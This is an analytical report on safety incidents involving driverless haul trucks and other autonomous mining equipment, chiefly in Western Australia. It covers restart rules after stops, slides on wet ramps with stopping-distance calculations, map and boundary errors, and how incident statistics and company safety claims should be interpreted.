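On 11 February 2019, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia, a driverless truck reversed into another that was parked. No people or manned vehicles were involved. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). The company added that its driverless trucks had travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres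 safely since 2012.

Press reports soon linked the collision to a network outage. *Not so autonomous*, an article on a mining news site, attributed it to a loss of Wi-Fi between the truck and the control centre, without saying who believed this. The West Australian newspaper, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, gave the most detailed account. In that account, the truck stopped when it lost communications. When the Wi-Fi returned, its laser sensor detected the truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed anyway.

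Haight and Burgess-Limerick rejected the company's denial. They wrote that there was clearly "an error of some kind" involving Wi-Fi communication, and that the consequences could have been quite different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck. In the 2024 white paper with their colleagues, they wrote more cautiously that there "appears" to have been a failure. Both documents rely on the newspaper's account and a short 2020 journal article, without new evidence from the truck. The regulator's public summary records only that one truck reversed into another.

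The company and the researchers may have meant different things by "failure". Gaines may have meant that no component broke and the software ran as written. If so, the truck reversed as designed, and the collision was caused by either a specification failure or a mistake by somebody who commanded the truck to move. Her statement would therefore not show that the system was safe.

If the newspaper had the sequence right, the main question is why the truck moved after detecting the one behind it. The sensor may have stopped detecting the parked truck, the software may have discarded the detection, or somebody may have cleared the stop remotely. Investigators should be able to tell which from the truck's logs. Burton reported that Fortescue was conducting a full investigation and that the state's mines department would review it. If the company's denial was accurate, a specification failure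 is the most likely explanation, but there is too little public evidence to be sure.

### Why a stopped truck keeps its last command

The rule behind exception mode is a likely common cause of the restarts. Under this rule, a truck should resume its last command once the block clears. The stop pauses the command without cancelling it, and nobody has to confirm that the ground around the truck is clear before it drives on.

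Only one regulator found that this rule played a part in an incident. The evidence that it did in the other incidents is weaker, and the dozer at Wilpinjong never paused.

| Incident | What held the machine still | What happened before it moved | Evidence that it resumed an old command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilpinjong | Nothing, until its tracks slipped | It was already reversing | None, because it was still carrying out its current command |
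| Western Australia, December 2019 | A safety bubble around another vehicle | Somebody deactivated that vehicle | WorkSafe WA's finding |
| Goonyella Riverside | Probably the loss of communications | Communications returned | Inference from the order of events |
| Christmas Creek | Lost Wi-Fi, then a truck detected behind it | Unknown | Weak inference from a newspaper's account |

As in the other cases, the dozer at Wilpinjong had a command that remained in force after conditions had changed. But once the dozer registered a fault, it could not resume until an operator selected it and restarted the operation. Haul trucks have a similar stop in suspended mode. Manufacturers can therefore already build machines that wait for a person before restarting, and the remaining question is which stops should require this.

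Automatic restarts suit production because driverless trucks stop often, usually for harmless reasons. They give way to other vehicles and stop when the network drops out. They also brake for objects that a human driver would ignore. Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks at one mine did this because their sensors could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that mines commonly linked their productivity gains from automation to machines being in use more of the time. A mine would lose some of that gain if a person had to restart the truck after every stop.

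A mine can lose hours of truck time after even a short interruption if a controller has to check each truck before it restarts. Suppose a network dropout stops 25 trucks for 30 seconds. If they all restart automatically, the mine loses about 12 minutes of truck time in total. If one controller has to check and release them in turn, at a minute each, the last truck waits 25 minutes and the fleet loses more than five hours. The numbers are invented, apart from the 25 trucks, which is one controller's estimate of a normal workload.

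There is also a safety argument for automatic restarts, because sending somebody out to every stopped truck puts more people on foot near heavy machines. Releasing trucks from the control room avoids this, but controllers cannot see much of the pit and are often overworked. Chirgwin saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, sometimes longer. A controller with 25 trucks to release might approve them all without checking properly.

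These arguments are sound for short stops. When a truck gives way at an intersection for ten seconds, very little is likely to change, and the old command is probably still safe. A long stop gives people time, and often a reason, to approach. In December 2019, the mine sent operators to the trucks because they had stopped. At Goonyella Riverside, the excavator operator left the cab during the outage. The rule applies equally to a ten-second stop and a long outage, even though the old command is less likely to be safe as time passes. A mine could keep automatic restarts for brief traffic stops and require a person to release a truck after a long stop or a lost connection.

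A truck that needs a person to release it would stay still even when somebody missed what its indicator lights showed, as both operators did in 2019. A mine might prefer to keep the rule and train people better. WorkSafe WA's first two direct causes in Report 286 support training, because the operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control and did not identify the mode. Training is worthwhile, but it has to work every time somebody approaches a truck, including at night and after many false alarms.

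It is unclear how widely manufacturers use the same rule. The machines at Wilpinjong and Goonyella Riverside were both Caterpillars, and Fortescue helped develop Caterpillar's autonomous haulage system, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. WorkSafe WA did not name the maker of the trucks in Report 286. Software changes, so a buyer should ask the supplier what the current version does after each kind of stop, and test it.

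### Similar reports from 2025 and 2026

Three later reports resemble parts of these incidents, though none clearly involves a restart. In December 2025 a lube attendant, who greases and refills machines, boarded a driverless haul truck in British Columbia without the required protection. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) describes the event in one sentence and does not mention the truck moving. The event shows that this kind of lapse was still happening six years after the near miss in Western Australia.

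In June 2026 two unauthorised vehicles entered an autonomous zone in the same province, again without the required layers of protection, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026). The summary does not list which layers were missing. If the vehicles were not reporting their positions, only the trucks' own sensors could have detected them. The excavator at Wilpinjong had less protection, because the dozer had no way to detect it.

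The closest match to Goonyella Riverside is a collision between a driverless truck and a mechanical shovel on 25 August 2025 at Escondida, BHP's copper mine in Chile. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* that a workers' union disclosed the collision and also said that a truck had overturned. The union, which has often criticised BHP, argued that the trucks endanger people who work around them, such as road maintenance workers. BHP said that no one was exposed in the shovel collision and that it was still investigating internally.

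When Australia's Mining Monthly reported on the collision at Goonyella Riverside, it had found no earlier collision between a driverless truck and an excavator in Australia, and said there might have been none anywhere. BHP has an interest in both Goonyella Riverside and Escondida, so it could compare the logs from the two mines. If the truck at Escondida had lost and regained its connection shortly before it hit the shovel, the restart rule would be the first thing to check.

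## Driverless trucks on roads that no longer matched their map or assumptions

Driverless trucks have crashed during ordinary hauling because the road was more slippery than the system allowed for, or because the map contained a road or boundary that people in the pit could not see. In these crashes, conditions differed from those the mine had planned for, and the trucks had no sensor that could detect the difference.

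### Three slides

At about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, heavy rain crossed BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, and an empty driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded driverless truck. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* gives their speeds at impact as about 14 km/h for the empty truck and 27 km/h for the loaded one. The empty truck's speed when it lost traction is not public and may have been much higher.

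BHP blamed "a fast-moving weather system". The company had a procedure for slowing its driverless fleet but had not applied it because the rain came too suddenly. The state regulator, DMIRS, issued an improvement notice to ensure the mine had adequate controls during the investigation. Andrew Chaplyn, the regulator's director of mine safety, told reporters that it was "critical that local conditions are verified".

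The truck mentioned earlier, which had "operated as designed" according to the engineers who analysed its data, slid on 25 July 2017. A regulator's summary, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, gives more detail. The driverless truck was going down a curved 7-degree ramp, empty, at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. The system applied medium braking, and the truck slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. Then it crossed the edge of its programmed path, which triggered "critical" braking. The truck slid left and came to rest against a windrow, nine seconds after it first lost traction and four seconds after the critical braking began. An initial investigation indicated that the mine had put too much water on the ramp.

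On 18 May 2018 a driverless truck going down a waste ramp slid, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side, where a driver would have been. The regulator attributed the rollover to the truck moving from wet ground to dry as it slid. Its summary doesn't explain further, but the tyres probably met little resistance as they slid sideways over the wet ground, then suddenly gripped the dry ground while the heavy body above them kept moving.

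### Why braking hard can make a slide worse

A tyre's grip is limited, and braking and steering both draw on it. The two forces act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. If braking takes 80% of the grip, about 60% is left for steering. If braking takes all of it, the truck slides in the direction it was already going, even with its front wheels turned.

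In *VLM-CASE* (2026), a study of self-driving road cars, one controller kept too small a gap ahead on a wet road at night, had to brake hard, ran out of grip for steering and failed to hold its heading. On snow, a controller with fixed assumptions completed 50% of its runs, while one that adapted to the actual grip completed all of them and stayed in its lane.

The haul trucks were programmed to brake hard after leaving their lane. This is sensible on a dry road, because a truck outside its lane may be heading for another vehicle. But trucks often leave their lane on a wet road because their tyres are already losing grip, and hard braking then uses up what remains.

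In February 2016, a driverless truck lost traction near an excavator, where a water truck had recently watered the road. It braked and slid out of its lane, then corrected its path and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. When its outline crossed the edge again, the system commanded a stop and the truck braked heavily. It slid about 20 metres and finished about 4 metres outside the lane. The short summary of the incident doesn't show whether gentler braking would have kept the truck in its lane. But Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking was the best response to a slide, even if the trucks worked as designed.

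### Stopping distance on the 7-degree ramp

A short formula gives the distance that a truck needs to stop on a downhill ramp:

d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

- *d* is the stopping distance in metres, measured from the moment the brakes act.
- *v* is the truck's speed in metres per second. The truck on the ramp was doing 47 km/h, or 13.06 metres per second.
- *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.
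- *μ* is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, called grip here. A higher number means more grip.
- *θ* is the angle of the slope, here 7 degrees. Its cosine is about 0.993 and its sine about 0.122.

In the brackets, μ cos θ is the grip that slows the truck, and sin θ is the pull of the slope, which works against that grip. The truck's weight cancels out. The formula assumes a straight ramp with the same grip all the way down, and brakes strong enough to use all the available grip.

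With a grip of 0.30, the term in brackets is 0.176 and the truck stops in about 49 metres. With a grip of 0.15, the term is only 0.027 and the truck needs about 320 metres. Halving the grip makes the stopping distance more than six times as long because gravity still pulls the truck downhill just as hard. If the grip falls below about 0.12, the truck cannot stop on the ramp at all.

Both grip values are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement from this ramp. A presentation at a technology forum of AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute, gives bands of grip values for comparison. The table applies the formula to one value from each band and to two even lower ones.

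| Grip (μ) | AusIMM's description of the band | Distance to stop from 47 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop in 49 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Safe for all vehicles | 23 m | 69 km/h |
| 0.40 | Caution required for haul trucks | 32 m | 59 km/h |
| 0.30 | Significant risk, restrictions needed | 49 m | 47 km/h |
| 0.20 | Extremely hazardous | 113 m | 31 km/h |
| 0.15 | Extremely hazardous | 320 m | 18 km/h |
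| 0.10 | Extremely hazardous | Does not stop | None |

No single speed limit suits both roads in the example. A truck that can stop within 49 metres from 47 km/h when the grip is 0.30 has to slow to 18 km/h to stop within that distance when the grip is 0.15. If the mine set the limit at 18 km/h all year, a truck would take over three minutes to drive down a kilometre of ramp, instead of 77 seconds. If it left the limit at 47 km/h, a truck on the slipperier road could take 320 metres to stop. A person or a sensor therefore has to check the road's condition so that the limit can change with it.

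The timings in the regulator's summary give a rough estimate of the real grip. The truck slowed from 47 to 9 km/h in the first five seconds, which on a 7-degree slope requires an average grip of about 0.34. It then took four seconds to lose the last 9 km/h, a grip of about 0.19, even though it was braking harder and had a windrow to help stop it. The ground may have been wetter there, and the truck may have been going faster than 9 km/h if that figure came from wheel speed. Still, the lower grip would be expected if the harder braking locked the wheels, because a locked tyre usually grips less than a rolling one.

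Easing off the brakes would not always help. With a grip of 0.15, a truck uses about four fifths of its grip just to hold a steady speed down this ramp, and it speeds up if it brakes any less. By then it has no good options, so the useful decision is how fast it should approach the ramp.

### Who was supposed to notice the water

Drivers in a manned fleet warn each other about bad stretches of road. A driverless truck has traction control, but this helps only after the wheels start to slip. Otherwise, the truck relies on people to set up speed zones on wet roads, according to a study of trucks at Jimblebar that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote.

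Controllers learn about water on the road only when someone in the pit reports it. They then have to find the right stretch and lower the speed limit. Meanwhile, a truck at 47 km/h covers almost 800 metres a minute. The storm at Jimblebar came late on a Saturday night, so anyone who could have noticed the wet road was working in the dark.

Control rooms are still not well equipped to respond to changing road conditions. According to *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026), dispatchers have to make urgent decisions by piecing together information from separate fleet, sensor and weather screens. Correcting a problem takes minutes after it is detected, and current dashboards do not measure this delay. Without that measurement, operators cannot tell whether they can impose a speed limit before a storm arrives.

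Mining Technology found that Western Australia's 2015 code of practice had no advice on heavy rain apart from a general statement about suspending operations "during adverse weather". Each mine had to decide how much rain counted as adverse, where to measure it and who could stop the trucks.

On the public evidence, the Jimblebar collision was a specification failure. None of the accounts mentions a broken part, and another truck with the same instructions would probably have slid on the same road. The mine had planned for dry roads and for wet roads where somebody had already lowered the speed, but the storm wet the road while the dry-weather speed was still in force.

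Both trucks at Jimblebar were driverless, so the collision put nobody at risk of injury. But a truck could slide near a person who trusts it too much, such as the light vehicle driver who failed to give way in January 2018. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think this combination could plausibly kill someone.

### Roads and boundaries that existed only in software

In August 2014, a driverless truck and a water cart collided at an unmarked intersection, which was also at Jimblebar, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. A controller had directed the truck to turn right there and drive around a loop to get under an excavator's bucket. The water cart was coming from the opposite direction.

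The truck detected the water cart in its path, but WorkSafe WA found that at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time to prevent the collision. At that speed a truck covers 11 metres a second, so detecting a vehicle in its path is much less useful than knowing beforehand that the vehicle will turn. The water cart driver tried to get out of the way and suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

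The map was accurate enough for the truck to drive the loop, but the mine had released the loop for trucks to use before anybody marked the intersection or told the drivers about it. WorkSafe WA listed inadequate change management for roads in the control system as a contributory cause.

In May 2018, a driverless drill crossed a line of cones because the boundary in its software was wrong. Somebody had updated the boundary incorrectly while moving the drill to another part of the drill pattern. The cones were in the right place and were a clear barrier to workers, but the drill followed its software boundary. Workers saw it coming up behind a manned drill and called the control room, and the controller stopped it about 15 metres away.

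A map can also be wrong only about whether an area is open. Driverless trucks at Jimblebar stayed out of a closed work area only if someone in a light vehicle had locked it electronically. Sometimes people forgot or did not press the button properly, and trucks drove in. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report a related problem in underground mines. Somebody activated automated equipment in an isolated area with several working faces, the places where miners dig, while people were at another face.

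The map around an excavator changes all the time, and the lanes for driverless trucks can switch from one side of the machine to the other as loading progresses. At Jimblebar, dozer operators who were not watching their screens were surprised that the system had put a lane through the area they were cleaning up.

The screens are supposed to prevent this, but they are easy to misread and take a driver's eyes off the road:

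- In December 2014 a light vehicle and a driverless truck stopped about 4 metres apart at a Y-shaped intersection. The driver had been looking at a screen mounted between the front seats.
- In January 2015 another driver could not find a truck's permission line on the screen and zoomed out to look for it. The driver then looked up to see the truck's headlights turning towards the vehicle.
- In June 2019 a water cart driver misread a truck's position on the map at night, with a light tower shining into the windscreen, and stopped 3 metres from it.

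In March 2016, a water cart driver who was wetting a section of a pit drove onto an active haul road and collided with a driverless truck. The driver had seen the truck on the screen and decided there was enough room. The truck detected the cart late because of the angle at which they met. It began to brake, but its wheels locked and lost grip, and it hit the cart. It is unclear from the summary whether the road under the truck was wet. Whether there was enough room depended on the truck's stopping distance, but the screen showed only where the truck was going.

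### Were these just badly kept roads and careless people?

Many people in mining would blame these events on the roads and the staff. After the collision at Jimblebar, *Another autonomous truck crash*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reported that road conditions appeared to be responsible, not the trucks' control system. Somebody had put too much water on the 7-degree ramp, somebody had left an intersection unmarked in 2014, and in the closed areas somebody had not pressed a button. On this view, mines should maintain their roads and supervise their staff, and the trucks' software needs no correction.

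Manned trucks slide as well. A weekly summary from the Government of British Columbia for December 2025 describes a loaded haul truck that slid about 400 metres from around 33 km/h and hit a berm, a bank at the side of the road. This truck presumably had a driver, because the summary labels autonomous trucks. Two autonomous trucks spun at similar speeds that week and slid about 15 and 30 metres. Haight and Burgess-Limerick acknowledge that nobody knows whether driverless trucks slide more often than manned ones overall.

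Overwatering is part of the cause, and a mine should correct it. But a mine that watered its roads perfectly would still have rain and snow, and its trucks would still approach a wet ramp at the speed set for a dry one. Mines also have to water their roads to control dust, so some wetness is normal. How much water is too much depends on the road material. Resources Safety & Health Queensland, the state's mine safety regulator, notes that some weathered clays have half the friction of some siltstones and sandstones.

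The Queensland guidance also says that drivers must adjust their speed to suit the road. In November 2025, the Government of British Columbia similarly told mines to remind operators "to drive according to the conditions". This is a reasonable instruction when there is a person in the cab. When a mine removes the driver, nobody adjusts the truck's speed to the conditions unless the new specification assigns that job to a sensor or a named person. If the mine responds to a slide by retraining its water cart drivers, it still has not decided who or what will slow the trucks when it rains.

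Supervision is a better explanation for the areas that workers forgot to lock, since locking them was a clear task that somebody failed to do. But a person who does a task many times a week will sometimes forget, and the system treated an area as open unless somebody locked it. A mine could have the area lock automatically when a light vehicle drives in, so that a worker who forgot to unlock it would leave it closed instead of open. Trucks would sometimes wait unnecessarily, and the mine would lose some production.

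Someone entered the wrong drill boundary, and the drill could not detect the error. Nothing in the public summary suggests that anyone had to compare the new boundary with the cones before the drill moved. Records of map errors should include both the mistake and the missing check, just as a broken part and a bad restart rule should both be recorded.

### What mines do about wet roads and changing maps now

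The clearest example of a new product that addresses overwatering is Caterpillar's driverless water truck, which works alongside the company's driverless haul trucks. Caterpillar announced it in *New Cat® 789D Autonomous Water Truck defeats dust and controls costs* (2025). Mining Magazine's *Caterpillar unveils first commercial autonomous water trucks* reports that it had been on trial for several years at Gudai-Darri, a Rio Tinto mine. According to iVT International, the truck varies its water flow with its speed and stops watering below a minimum speed that the mine sets. Without these controls, a water truck slowing for an intersection would soak the road where other trucks most need to brake. MTE Expos' *New autonomous water truck defeats dust and controls costs* adds that the truck's software uses traffic, weather and road conditions to determine where to water and how many passes to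 make.

This could well prevent a repeat of the slide on the 7-degree ramp, although the announcements include no figures on slides before and after. It would also keep water cart drivers out of collisions like the one in 2014. But it does nothing about roads wet from rain, and it takes another person off the haul roads who could have warned the control room about a slippery ramp.

Reports from last winter suggest that weather is still a problem. In the week to 1 March 2026, the Government of British Columbia listed five slides or spins under its heading for autonomous equipment. Two of the trucks stopped in the oncoming lane, one of them after sliding on a ramp at about 35 km/h. Another turned 180 degrees and slid about 75 metres. In the same week, an unauthorised vehicle entered an autonomous zone without the required protection. The summary doesn't name the mines, so it is unclear whether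 the vehicle was near any of the sliding trucks.

Manual control does not reliably prevent accidents on such roads. In November 2025, a driverless truck in British Columbia slid as it left a workshop, and a guide took control. When the guide tried to move the truck, it slid backwards more than 80 metres into a berm.

Researchers have tried to measure grip from the vehicle itself. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a method that compares a car's commanded speed with its actual speed and treats a large difference as a slip. It then estimates grip from the strongest acceleration measured while the wheels were not slipping. The estimates were within 5–10% of force-gauge measurements. The vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car on tile and cardboard, so a haul truck on wet clay would be a much harder test.

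The method also cannot measure how much grip is available while a vehicle accelerates and brakes gently, so a mine truck cruising towards a wet ramp would gather little data on grip before it had to slow down. The trucks behind it could benefit more, because if one truck slipped, the system could lower the speed limit on that stretch for the rest of the fleet without waiting for a radio call. Buyers should ask whether a supplier's system does this.

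Mines still depend largely on planning and people. In *Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems*, Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues (2026) review the research and treat speed zones and road-condition monitoring as part of day-to-day planning for driverless haulage. They list "reduced in-cab human adaptability" among the changes planners must allow for. They also want mines to consider road maintenance when designing the pit, because a ramp's slope and surface largely determine how much rain the trucks can cope with.

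There is less recent public information about map changes. After the 2014 collision, mines in Western Australia began using software that predicts where manned vehicles are heading, so that a driverless truck can slow down before their paths cross. This would have helped the water cart driver even without a sign at the intersection. The software can't help a vehicle that isn't reporting its position, and it doesn't check whether a road on the map is marked on the ground. People still build the map and, as Pascoe found, adapt the work locally to fit the automated system, so someone still has to inspect a new intersection before the first truck turns there.

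## What the mining incident counts show

The best public data for estimating how common specification failures are come from Western Australia, where the mines regulator publishes short summaries of incidents that mines report. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found 53 summaries involving driverless haul trucks from January 2010 to May 2021. Many of the incidents in the last two sections come from this set.

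### Sorting the 53 summaries

In ten of the incidents, a truck lost traction on a wet road. In another 18, a manned vehicle such as a water cart or grader moved into a truck's permission line and the truck braked. Seven of those 18 ended in a collision. The remaining 25 incidents were of other kinds.

If the only specification failures were the traction losses, where the operating envelope did not cover wet roads, the share is 10 out of 53, or 19%. If all the crossings were specification failures too, it is 28 out of 53, or 53%. The true share could fall outside this range. Worn tyres or weak brakes may have caused some of the slides, which would make 19% too high. The 53% assumes that none of the other 25 incidents was a specification failure. If all of them were, the share would be 100%.

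Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe most of those 25. The table combines their descriptions with the classifications reached earlier.

| Kind of incident | Number | Specification failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck loses traction on a wet road | 10 | Probably |
| Manned vehicle crosses a truck's path | 18 | One yes, one no, 16 undecided |
| Mechanical or electrical part fails | 10 | No, unless a bad rule made it worse |
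| Lightning strike, accidental mode change, passing-lane collision, near miss in exception mode | 4 | Yes or probably |
| Truck reverses into a parked truck at Christmas Creek | 1 | Undecided |
| Person is driving the truck manually | 3 | Undecided |
| Smoke comes from a tyre | 1 | Undecided |
| No public description in either review | 6 | Undecided |

The six incidents in the last row are those left after subtracting the other rows from 53. The correct number may be seven, because the passing-lane collision could also be one of the three incidents under manual driving.

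Counting only the ten slides, the four incidents in the fourth row and the 2014 collision at the unmarked intersection gives a low estimate of 15 out of 53 incidents, or 28%. Excluding only the ten part failures and the incident in which a light vehicle driver failed to give way gives a high estimate of 42, or 79%.

This range is even wider than 19% to 53%, but its low estimate is still above the 19% of incidents that began with a failed mechanical or electrical part. A hazard analysis that covered only failed parts would probably have missed more than a quarter of these incidents.

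Some of the ten component failures may need a second entry for a bad braking rule, because Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention failures that led to emergency braking and then loss of control.

### What would narrow the range

The crossings affect the estimate most, because classifying the 16 undecided ones could change it by up to 30 percentage points. The two reviews quote six of the 18 crossings at length, and in five of them the screen in the manned vehicle played a part. If all five were failures in what people could see, the low estimate rises to 19 out of 53, or 36%. But the reviews quote these crossings to illustrate problems with screens, so screens may have played a part less often in the other 12.

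To settle the rest, an investigator would need to know what each driver could see, whether the intersection had signs, and whether other drivers had done the same thing there. Brake tests and tyre inspections would be the useful evidence for the slides. The engineers' finding that a truck "operated as designed" covers only the slide on the 7-degree ramp.

The regulator may already hold much of this information. Several summaries note that an investigation had started but don't give its result. Publishing the results, even in a line each, would help more than collecting new incidents.

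Even if all 53 incidents were sorted, the long-run share of specification failures would remain somewhat uncertain, because the sample is small. If half were specification failures, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, assuming the incidents are independent and typical.

### One mine's 998 incidents

A mine records far more incidents than it has to report to the regulator. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 truck incidents at one mine from financial year 2014 to financial year 2018, while it was switching to driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar. Driverless trucks were involved in 432 of the incidents, about eight times as many as the regulator's summaries contain for the whole state over 11 years.

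Manual trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven, and driverless trucks averaged 866, which is 11% lower. But Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the paper that reports these figures as evidence of a fall of more than 90%.

The 11% compares manual trucks with driverless trucks over the whole period, while the fall of more than 90% compares the mine's incident rate in 2014 with its rate in 2018, counting both kinds of truck. The rate for the whole mine went from 589 incidents per million hours in 2014 to 858, 724 and 540 in the next three years, and then to 51 in 2018. So almost all of the fall came in the final year. Pascoe and colleagues attribute it to fewer incidents and more hours of driving.

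Pascoe and colleagues give the mine's average for the whole period as 921 incidents per million hours, which is higher than the rate in any single year. The yearly rates and the overall average therefore cannot both come from the same incidents and hours. Someone with the mine's records could find the mistake. Until someone does, a safety case should not rely on the fall of more than 90%, and the 11% needs checking too.

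### What changed when the drivers left

The kinds of incident changed much more than the overall rate did. The table gives some of the counts, with rates calculated from the hours that the paper's averages imply.

| | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Per million hours | 233 | 6 |
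| Incidents linked to road conditions | 32 | 116 |
| Per million hours | 55 | 233 |

The fall in injuries is the clearest benefit. Drivers mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks, from causes such as heavy loading, rough roads and long hours in the seat. Those injuries stop when nobody is in the cab. The three technicians were hurt while refuelling trucks, testing them or diagnosing faults, and one put a hand into a spinning laser sensor that looked stationary.

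The most common hazard in the manual incidents was driver awareness (25%), while in the driverless ones it was road conditions (27%). Per hour, driverless trucks had about four times as many incidents linked to road conditions as manned trucks. This suggests that they slid more often at this mine, but part of the difference may come from how incidents were detected. A driverless system registers when a truck's outline crosses the edge of its lane, but when a driver drifts a metre and corrects, the incident may go unrecorded.

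How the mine records incidents also affects the overall comparison. Three quarters of the driverless incidents were either lane breaches or "proximity detections", in which the system detected a possible collision with another machine. Without those two categories, the driverless rate would be about 214 per million hours, 78% below the manual rate. Excluding them all would overstate the advantage of driverless trucks, because some lane breaches were serious slides. But the measured advantage can range from 11% to 78% depending on which incidents the mine counts.

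Pascoe and colleagues' list of hazards also provides a rough check on the statewide estimate. Technology and mechanical breakdowns and tyre separations caused only nine of the 432 driverless incidents, or 2%. If broken equipment also caused all 38 communication losses, the hardware share rises to 11%. Road conditions account for 27% of incidents, or 53% together with incidents involving clean-up machines, road maintenance machines, light vehicles and operators who were unaware of a truck.

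Those two figures are close to the 19% and 53% from the regulator's summaries. However, the sources overlap and grouping the hazards differently would give different totals, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. In both sources, broken parts appear to cause a minority of recorded incidents.

### Company claims of 75% to 90%

Mining companies report much larger safety gains than 11%. BHP's *Automation data is making work safer, smarter and faster* (2021) says that heavy vehicle safety incidents at Jimblebar fell by 80%. Brandon Craig, the head of BHP's iron ore business in Western Australia, presented the company's *Western Australia Iron Ore update* (2022). Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote him as saying that Jimblebar's autonomous trucks had 75% fewer collision incidents than BHP's non-autonomous mines. Laura Tyler, BHP's chief technical officer, claimed in AMSJ's *Employer rolls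 out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities* that vehicle near misses "with a fatality potential" had fallen by 90% at Jimblebar and Newman.

Rio Tinto's comparison gives a similar result. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, its autonomous sites had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours, about 90% fewer than the 2.76 at its manual sites.

These claims could all be true alongside the 11%, because they mostly count more serious events. Removing the driver also changes which events are serious. When two driverless trucks collided in the rain at Jimblebar in 2019, nobody was in either cab. The same collision between manned trucks could certainly have been fatal. A mine could therefore report far fewer potentially fatal near misses even if its trucks slid and collided as often as before.

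That would still be an improvement for the people who used to drive the trucks, but it is weaker evidence of safety for the water cart drivers and technicians who still work among them. A buyer should ask for a separate list of near misses that involved people on foot or in manned vehicles.

Rates from different companies are not comparable either, because they cover different kinds of incidents. Pascoe and colleagues counted everything from sore backs to damaged fuel hoses at Jimblebar, while Rio Tinto counted only near collisions. Jimblebar's rate for manual trucks, 968 incidents per million hours, is about 350 times Rio Tinto's 2.76, but Jimblebar was not 350 times as dangerous.

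How incidents are filed can also bias a company's count. A company that searched only its safety records would miss any incidents involving driverless trucks that were filed under "financial", as many were at Jimblebar, so the trucks would look better than they were.

### Hours, encounters and a changing mine

An incident rate also depends on the measure of work the company divides by. Rio Tinto uses truck hours, Fortescue has quoted kilometres, and The Construction Index reports Roy Hill's work in tonnes moved. An outsider cannot convert between these measures without knowing the routes, speeds and loads.

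None of these units measures how often a truck comes near people. One truck can drive all night on a closed circuit without encountering anyone, while another crosses paths with graders and light vehicles every few minutes. AMSJ reports 41 converted haul trucks and around 185 other pieces of equipment at BHP's South Flank mine. For incidents at crossings, the number of times a manned vehicle enters a truck's route would be a better denominator than hours.

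The 53 summaries do not include a denominator, such as the number of trucks or their hours of operation, so they cannot be used to determine whether driverless trucks became safer as their numbers grew. They can be used to estimate the proportion of incidents that were specification failures, but not the rate at which those failures occurred. One type of incident can also make up a larger share of the total without becoming more common. For example, the share of slides would rise if mines prevented half the crossings and changed nothing else.

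Mines change many things while they automate, so comparisons over time can't easily show which change helped. Potentially fatal events across BHP's iron ore mines in Western Australia fell by 65% between financial years 2018 and 2022. BHP partly credited automation, but it was also introducing an anti-collision programme for other mobile equipment. Comparisons between sites have a similar problem. Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so they may differ from its manual sites in roads, weather and training.

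Early figures can also make current trucks look worse than they are. In the first years at Jimblebar, a truck doing 60 km/h would brake sharply as soon as it reached a 20 km/h zone, and some left their lanes as a result. The software that predicts where manned vehicles are heading also arrived partway through the period the figures cover. Because that period ends in 2018, a buyer today needs more recent figures for the version on sale.

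### Places that publish little

Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 US injury and near-miss records from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. This result is hard to interpret because their word search would have missed any record that didn't mention automation, and there may have been few automated machines to report on.

Western Australia now publishes a monthly digest of mining incidents, but the web pages for two recent editions do not give the figures needed to extend the count that stopped in May 2021. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) covers collisions and traffic management. Its page lists light vehicles, haulage vehicles and mobile plant, with no separate count for driverless trucks. The page for the *Incident Summary March 2026 edition* (2026) covers light vehicle rollovers, a scaffolder's unsafe anchor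 point and a firefighting robot that contained a truck fire.

British Columbia's weekly summaries label autonomous equipment but don't give truck hours, so readers can't use them to calculate how often slides and unauthorised entries happen. Any regulator's incident form would be much more useful with two extra fields, one for whether the machine was driving itself and one for whether the investigation found a failed part. In Queensland, a union representative told Australia's Mining Monthly that the state's coal mine safety law needed updating for autonomous machinery, and such an update could include both fields.

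The largest gap in the incident counts is China, which has about two thirds of the world's driverless trucks. It could narrow if Chinese systems spread abroad. Nordqvist reports that CiDi is preparing a larger deployment in Australia, where its trucks would come under Australian reporting rules.

### Has a driverless haul truck killed anyone?

A search of news coverage found no death attributed to a driverless haul truck. The search was not exhaustive and might have missed a death in a country that publishes little.

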